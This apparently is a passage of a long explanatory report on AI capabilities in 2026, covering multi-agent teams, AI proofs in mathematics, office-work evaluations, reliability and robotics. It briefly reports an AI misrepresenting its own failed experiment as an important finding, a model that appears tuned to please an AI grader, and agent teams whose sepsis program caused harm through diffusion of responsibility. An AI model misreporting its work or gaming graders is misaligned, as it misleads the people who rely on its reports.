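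The researchers give two reasons for the losses. Splitting a fixed budget of tokens leaves each agent fewer to reason with, and agents must condense what they know into short messages, which lose detail. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. That threshold is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results.

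Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork comes from using more computing power. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team only tied with a single agent, even when the team had two to three times as much compute. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 existing programs from a working copy and its documentation, without the source code. Teams with a lead agent did better than one agent alone, but they cost three to seven times as much and generally took longer.

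Extra agents helped most with planning, because they could investigate different parts of the program's behaviour at once. Adding coders and testers beyond four workers helped little. More coders meant more separate files, which the lead had to fit together. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams building applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as teams grew to about eight members, then more as coordination took up more of the work.

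*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to use 100 copies of a small model. The copies worked alone, in ten teams of ten, or as one team of 100. Team members shared an online forum but had no manager. The 12 tasks included writing fast code for AI chips, formalising a mathematical proof and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Each copy worked for 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt, so the experimenters could keep the best one.

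The ten small teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat the single large team by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where the researchers tested it. The large team scored lower on all four with 100 members than with 64.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best of *N* attempts:

expected best score = μ + σ × *a*

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation (how widely attempts vary), and *a* is a number that grows very slowly with *N*. It is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. On one of the tasks, classifying the members of a network, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts about 82 points for the best of 100 lone agents, 92 for the best of ten teams, and only about 90 for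 the best of 1,000 lone agents. A single team of 100 makes just one attempt, so it can't benefit from picking the best of several.

The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and it predicted the right winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. Collaboration itself also helped on the network task, where one team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten agents working separately scored 69.1. Communication can thus help a small group more than it hinders it, even though it becomes a burden in a large one.

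These studies disagree on whether a team needs a manager. Wang and colleagues found that adding one made their teams worse, while Kim and colleagues found that a central coordinator stopped many errors from spreading. Managers may matter less when a program already scores every attempt.

### Identical copies, identical mistakes

Asking several advisers the same question helps only if they make different mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 78 per cent of the time. With 101 such advisers, it will almost never be wrong. But if they are all wrong on the same questions, the vote will be right only 70 per cent of the time, however many advisers there are. Copies of one model fall between these cases. Their answers vary because models choose tokens partly at random, but the copies learned from the same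 data and may make the same mistakes. A copy that checks another copy's work may therefore miss its errors.

Even correct information can lead identical copies to a bad result. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it. One server could handle six jobs and the other could handle two, so the group could finish eight. All nine agents received the same evidence that the larger server, which had been down, was working again.

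In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose the larger server, and the group finished about six jobs while the smaller server went unused. Any one agent would have done better by switching, since its job was certain to succeed on the empty server but had only a six in nine chance on the crowded one. The fifth model's agents tended to choose the smaller server and finished fewer than five jobs on average.

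The researchers then gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for. The average rose to 7.25 jobs with two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-6.1 Sol's groups did worse when all nine agents got the same number than when they got none. Small differences between copies can therefore be useful, but they don't help every model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 kept sending every job to the larger server.

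### Work that no agent takes on

A team can also fail at a task that every member could do alone. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. One task was to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

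With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's general ability therefore didn't predict how safely its teams would behave.

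The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the sepsis gap but explained the news results less well. Each coder had kept to its assigned part, as developers usually want agents to do.

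Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a safety document from the manager with one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and able to change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent's results. The experiments covered only Anthropic's models. Because the two goals conflicted, the teams that caught fewer sepsis cases also saved money, so part of the gap reflects a different choice rather than poorer work.

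Agents that each serve a different user can also do worse than one agent serving everybody. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios in which several people shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could send messages and 7 per cent when they couldn't.

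The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything also fell, from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Adding a team lead improved the results at every team size. In the clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent. Much of the loss therefore came from how people had set up the teams, and better instructions could remove it.

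### The 950-agent search

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the results of a search well suited to many copies. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and used some 210 million tokens. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases and narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates, then to 20.

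SMARTmania's Czech report *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco, co vědcům uniklo* describes the decisive step. A supervising agent sent a second agent to check the DNA next to an odd group of these enzymes, which came from viruses that infect bacteria. The second agent read the DNA as a plain string of letters and noticed a repeating pattern, which its instructions had not mentioned. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent measured the repeats, searched the literature and wrote a report for the human scientists.

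Anthropic estimated that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis. The 950 agents took 21 hours, which is 16 times as fast as a scientist who needs two weeks and about 100 times as fast as one who needs three months, but far from 950 times as fast in either case. They saved time by doing a great deal of work at once, but they probably didn't save effort. They used 210 million tokens, which is about 875 working days at the rate of human thought used in Epoch AI's estimates.

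Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this within days. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, he had studied the enzymes since first coming across them in 2022. He and his colleagues had shared unpublished drafts and findings with Claude while using it for their work, and said they had identified the repeats more than a year earlier. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and had not given its biology team access to them.

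Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says the more plausible explanation is that people guided the search more than the company suggested. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Anthropic's scientists had also given the agents five example enzymes to start with.

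Mestre's earlier work weakens the claim that Claude found something nobody knew, and questions about how much guidance Claude received make it unclear how much of the judgement was its own. The search is better evidence that copies can cover a huge amount of material quickly. People still did all the laboratory work, and as of October nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

### Agents compared with a real firm

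A company with a thousand employees is also less than a thousand times as productive as one person, because Amdahl's law applies to its staff and they spend time in meetings and waiting for approval. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends using research on the growth of firms to judge when another agent is worth adding. Firms gain from size at first, then lose efficiency as they become harder to run.

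Human organisations also leave necessary work undone. Sotala describes the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why large groups co-operate badly. When everyone benefits from a result and each person's contribution makes little difference, each person has a reason to let others do the work. Copies of an AI need not have private interests, and without them they would lack that reason. But the inactive agents in Paliskara's experiment show that a group can leave work undone even without selfishness, because no member takes charge of setting priorities.

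The experiments above compare agent teams with single agents, not with human staff on the same task, so they don't show which kind of organisation loses more to coordination. Copies have one clear disadvantage, which is that their mistakes are more likely to coincide. Their main advantage is that an operator who finds a better procedure can give it to every copy at once, while a firm has to retrain its people. The operator can also have many copies do the same job and keep only the best result. Few companies would pay ten teams to work this way, but it was the best way to use 100 copies when a program could score the work.

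## Where does AI already think better than experts, and where does it not?

The argument's second premise requires high-quality thinking as well as speed and numbers. By late 2026, AI had overtaken the best human experts at solving open problems in mathematics and beaten general doctors at diagnosing simulated patients. In research and design work, the same generation of models still fell below the standard one employer expects of its staff. They also sometimes failed questions that most people find easy.

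### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

The clearest results come from mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero), which govern how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Riemann conjectured that every zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from those at the negative even integers.

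Alpöge published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a mathematical argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community confirmed a day later that all 175,187 files compiled, the final theorem matched Riemann's statement, and the proof relied on no unproven assumptions. Several independently written checking programs agreed. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the argument.

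Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. In his announcement, quoted in TheZvi's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude then made dozens of advances and "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is strong evidence of what an AI can add to a first-rate mathematician's work, but weaker evidence that Claude would have found the approach alone.

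OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 involved much less human guidance. The company gave about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model, mostly with one standard prompt, and published results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's public ChatGPT Pro service, a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. About two in five results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had one.

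OpenAI's model produced a result on only 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems, though mathematicians had solved none of them. Its weak spots are hard to find because, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out, the company has not said which problems the model failed on. OpenAI also chose the problems itself, so the release gives little evidence of whether a model can tell which questions are worth asking.

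AI also produced two of the year's largest results in theoretical computer science, where claims can be proved as in mathematics. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method could do better than 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed *c* above zero, so adding a fixed number of variables would always double the work. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a Lean proof accompanied the result and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), credits an internal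 Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input.

The second result settled how fast a computer can multiply two large grids of numbers, called matrices. The textbook method takes about *n*³ operations for grids with *n* rows and *n* columns, so doubling *n* makes the job eight times as long. Over decades, people had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). For very large grids, doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, and no method can do better. When OpenAI published the faster method in October, commentators collected in *New Math from OpenAI* (TheZvi, 2026) had found no case in which it saved time in practice.

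These successes are part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI results came from the easier route of finding a single counterexample, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

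Mathematicians disagree about how original the work is. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) observed in July that even the best AI results had only applied known techniques. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said much the same about a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis from OpenAI's October release, but at first glance he thought the full proof used very different ideas, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. A few days after the Riemann proof, Claude also proved Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about the limits of computation. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools it used, so the July description already looks out of date.

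### Diagnosis, games and software

In medicine, an AI system has diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than general physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) summarises the study, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of general physicians worked through the same kind of case, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, 36 per cent. The gap was smaller on more typical emergency cases, where the AI was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

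A hospital would normally refer the hardest of these cases to a specialist, so the 36 per cent understates what medicine as a whole can do. Simulated patients also answer in words and test results, so the doctor doesn't have to notice an odd gait or coax out an embarrassing symptom. Still, the emergency cases suggest that the AI's lead is not limited to rare diseases.

AI has also caught up with humans on at least one test designed to prevent players from relying on memorised knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model beat the foundation's baseline for human efficiency on 96 per cent of levels.

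AI models can now work on a single software job for days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days. The system starts up on a laptop and has its own core, disk and network drivers, windows and a login screen. Nobody has compared the prototype with what a team of engineers would have built, but eight days is far too long for a model to rely on lucky first guesses.

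### Ordinary office work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded them as it would grade an employee. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

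*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, than at spotting a pattern in examples or exercising judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow, but crammed so much into a chart that it communicated little.

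A second round in November tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Two Claude models reached the level of a hired contractor at analysing a data centre, though. In research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

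A score of 82 per cent may still be useful to an employer, but someone skilled at the job has to find and fix the missing 18 per cent. The test covers one small research organisation with exacting standards, so it can't show how the models would do in an average office. But models also fell short of full marks on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest of the models that Anthropic compared in November, at 53.9 per cent.

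Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, thinks the AI model Fable 5.2 comes close to matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still falls well behind them in important parts of many tasks. He calls this uneven profile "Jagged AGI" in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. In one test, he gave the model a small keyboard with a few light-up keys and asked for a game console. He could find no public instructions for programming the keyboard, but the model worked out how to control the keys by reading the code of two existing apps, then wrote six games, all from a single prompt.

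### Peak performance and reliability

The mathematical results show what AI can do at its best, but employers also care about how badly it can perform. Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

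Professional questions show a similar problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts. These questions require figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. If every question were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would answer about 91 per cent correctly on a single try (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). Some questions are harder than others, so the single-try figure is probably lower.

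Such errors matter less when something catches them. If a program can recognise a correct answer, an AI can make 100 attempts and needs only one to succeed. Now suppose a job has 20 unchecked steps, and a mistake in any one spoils the result. The table shows the chance of success in each case, assuming that attempts and steps succeed or fail independently.

| Chance of success on one attempt or step | At least one success in 100 checked attempts | All 20 unchecked steps correct |
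|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | practically zero |
| 10% | over 99.9% | practically zero |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 97% | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

A model that solves a problem once in ten tries is excellent when Lean can check its proofs, but useless when it has to complete 20 such tasks in a row unaided. This largely explains how the same models can beat every mathematician and still disappoint a research manager. Without a program to check its answers, a model has to judge its own attempts, and Epoch AI's November test suggests that its judgment is unreliable.

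Automatic checking also helps during training, because developers can let a model practise on millions of problems and reward the right answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom TheZvi quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested. By the same reasoning, progress should be slower where only an experienced person can judge the answer, because that judgment is expensive and a model can easily win approval for the wrong reasons.

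Even in mathematics, a program checks only part of what people want. The Riemann proof was correct at 17 million lines, but Alpöge himself said the code was full of garbage, and others soon cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Lean, the program that checks the proofs, accepted all three versions. It also doesn't check whether somebody has asked the right question. On Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, some have produced valid proofs for problems that people had mistranslated into Lean, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

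### A lasting limit or a lag?

AI's weaknesses may be temporary, as they were in mathematics. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London compared the leading models of mid-2026 with "a solid and indefatigable PhD student", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). Within months they had outdone the whole profession. Forecasters had not expected this. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

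AI has also improved at work that is harder to check. In October 2025, Jones reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that human judges had found only 2.5 per cent of the best agent's work acceptable in a trial of real freelance projects. A year later, Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch AI's two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's leading model then rose 17 points in about a month.

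OpenAI's leading model did not improve between the same two rounds, although the newer version roughly ties with Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, TheZvi describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and seems very good at pleasing an AI grader. Better scores on checkable tasks therefore do not automatically bring better judgement. Developers may have to train for judgement separately, and Anthropic's gain suggests they can.

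Some questions cannot be tested quickly, however intelligent the system. Defector argues that AI will advance fastest in purely deductive fields and more slowly as a science depends more on observation, because only an experiment can decide between two consistent theories of physics. A smarter system could choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for the results, so this limit is likely to outlast the others.

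Extra computing power helps less with visual perception than with AI's other weaknesses. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. A model that misreads a picture reasons from the wrong facts, however long it thinks. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 sees better than its predecessor, so this weakness too may be temporary, but fixing it will require better models rather than more reasoning time.

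## Can an AI use machines as well as people use their hands?

The argument's third premise is that the same intelligence can operate machines. The history of robotics gives some reason to doubt this, since computers could calculate better than any accountant long before a robot could reliably pick up a drinks can. Roboticists call this pattern *Moravec's paradox*, after Hans Moravec. Machines tend to struggle with tasks people find effortless, such as handling objects, but can easily do many that people find hard.

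How hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computing it takes. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had far longer to perfect seeing and moving than reasoning. In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), he added that people do sums with brain tissue that evolved for other purposes, and take minutes over a calculation that a few hundred neurons wired for the job could do in milliseconds.

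Robots probably lacked more than computing power. Moravec estimated that ten billion instructions a second, roughly the power of a guppy's brain, would be enough to guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar surroundings. Desktop computers had reached that speed by 2008, yet the general-purpose robots he expected by 2010 did not appear. Nobody could write down the rules for handling a towel, and computers had few recordings to learn them from.

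Since then the difficulty has narrowed from moving a body to moving other things. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The fastest robot of the year before took more than 20 seconds. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) explains why such feats are weak evidence that robots can do useful work. A runner or dancer touches only the floor, which, as one robotics executive put it, "doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to being picked up, and the robot has to predict how.

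### From an instruction to a movement

Many advanced robots divide the work of control between layers that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, describes three of them. If someone tells such a robot to clean up a spill, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A language model that can also read images breaks the job into steps. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, produced steps such as "obtain a rag" and "navigate to the spill".
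2. A *robot policy*, the trained model that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements, carries out each step. It receives the latest images and the positions of the joints, and puts out the positions the joints should move to next. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it, then look again. The policy in Helix 02 sets new targets 200 times a second.
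3. A faster controller turns those targets into commands for the motors and keeps the robot balanced. In Helix 02 it runs 1,000 times a second.

If the rag starts to slip, the policy can tighten the grip within a few hundredths of a second, without waiting for the language model to respond.

A large language model is too slow to control a robot by itself. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra make a four-legged robot walk by sending it 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted only five seconds. Each command had to be ready in 20 milliseconds, which is enough time to write two or three tokens at the 125 tokens a second that Epoch AI calculated for a large model. Even a very clever digital mind would therefore need something like reflexes, which a small policy running on the robot can supply.

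Separating the planner from the policy has a drawback. A model from Physical Intelligence, a leading developer of robot policies, can retain at most 15 minutes of what it has done, and only by condensing its observations into text. People who rebuild an engine keep track of the job for hours, and often change the plan because of something they felt or saw while loosening a bolt. Understanding AI doubts that a separate planner and policy could do this as well as people do.

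### Where the training data comes from

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. No similar collection of recorded hand movements existed, so robotics companies have had to create one.

The most direct way to collect training data is remote operation. A person moves a second copy of the robot, or wears a headset and holds controllers, and the robot repeats the movements. Each recording pairs the robot's camera images with its joint movements, which is the relationship a policy has to learn. But an hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai where people steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including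 a mock convenience store.

Good general training reduces the number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a new task. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes LingBot-VA 2.0, a robot control policy first trained on video together with actions to learn how a scene changes when a robot moves. Its developers then gave it 20 remotely operated demonstrations of each household task and used a single version for all the tasks. It succeeded more often than π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence.

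Video of people doing chores is far cheaper to collect. Figure calls its collection of such video Index. According to Levi, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, more than 86,000 people a week contribute to it through a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. The Chinese company Xiaomi trained the policy in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) on just over 100,000 hours of recorded real-world movements. Index adds that many hours in about two days, but an hour of video contains less information, because it shows where a hand went but not how hard it squeezed or what commands would make a robot's motors do the same.

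A simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster than a real one and breaks nothing when it falls. OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, had about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a drawback that Jim Fan of Nvidia calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot can perform a routine perfectly in the conditions it practised in, then crash when it meets an unexpected kerb. Accurate simulation is fairly easy for a floor but harder for an object like a half-empty bag of crisps.

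Robots at work can also record their own successes and failures. One Californian robotics executive estimates that 10,000 robots would produce training data much faster than YouTube gains video. But a company first has to sell that many, and few customers want robots that haven't yet learned the job. Remote operators can help by taking over when a robot gets stuck, which also produces a new demonstration.

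### Was the controller the missing part?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that machines have been good enough for skilled physical work for decades, provided somebody competent controls them. People have handled radioactive material with remotely controlled arms since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great expense.

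Binder adds that the hand matters less than the mind using it. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and today's robot hands are better than these hooks. He also argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the skills to run a robot. Mechanical engineering and animation, for example, require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move.

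Some of today's robots have hardware that can do tasks their software can't handle alone. When Tesla's humanoids served drinks at a party in 2024, people were apparently controlling them remotely. 1X, the maker of the home robot NEO, will let owners book a remote human expert for chores the robot can't manage alone, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

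The examples show that remote control can produce skilled work, but not that the work is fast or cheap. Binder says that people used it where nobody could be present, and that taking an hour to move a piece of plutonium was acceptable. A split-hook user also has a working shoulder and elbow, through which they can feel the weight of the load. According to the roboticist Benjie Holson, the equipment that companies use to collect robot training data has no force feedback at the wrist, little control over separate fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of one to three centimetres. A policy that only copies a remote operator will have the same limits.

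### Touch

Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In September 2025 he argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that humanoid robots lack the sense of touch that dexterity requires. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to pressure and others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force.

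Brooks illustrates this with two films from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, struggles to turn one the right way round, and takes four times as long.

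Brooks argues that learning from large amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers had already found ways to capture and store what matters to human senses. Telephone engineers, for instance, had spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand it. No one has developed a comparable way to record, transmit and play back touch. Adding more video won't supply the information a hand relies on if video doesn't capture it.

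The match films also give Binder some support, because the woman did light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice, but losing the most sensitive part of her touch only slowed her down. A robot can make up for some slowness by working longer hours. If it takes four times as long as a person and works 20 hours a day, it does five hours' worth of human work, a little over half a shift. Extra time doesn't help, though, when a clumsy squeeze breaks the part.

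Robot hands have improved since Brooks wrote. Nakamura (2026), in *現実世界と向き合うための「手」に注目するロボット企業たち*, reports that a new hand from 1X can move in 25 independent ways, compared with about 27 for a human hand. The Figure 03 robot can detect a force as light as three grams with its fingertips and has removed a single pill from a medicine box, according to The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. The robot also has cameras in its palms, which help when a hand blocks the main camera's view just as it closes on an object, a problem Smith describes in *Handle with care*.

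Matching a human hand on one measure is easier than matching it on all of them. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* notes that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for heavy use. Brooks says no one has made jointed fingers tough enough either, and most factory robots still use two parallel jaws or a suction cup. Binder's claim that hardware is not the bottleneck is therefore much more convincing for arms than for fingers.

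Brooks and Binder disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Brooks argues against the idea that a humanoid could take over any existing job without anyone changing the job. He makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but his essay also describes how companies have worked around robots' lack of dexterity. For example, online retailers now send many goods in soft packages, partly because suction cups can grab them easily. Binder expects AI to make this kind of change throughout industry. A robot doesn't need to grip a drill made for human fingers if an engineer can bolt the drill to its arm. However, the first machines will still have to work in buildings and on equipment that people designed for hands.

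### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure ran the largest recent test of a humanoid in ordinary surroundings. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robot to work in them. The robot ran Helix 2.5, a policy Figure had trained on Index. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules for the test's three chores.

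| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Fold towels | The four corners within an inch of each other | Three minutes per towel |
| Make a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, fabric smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

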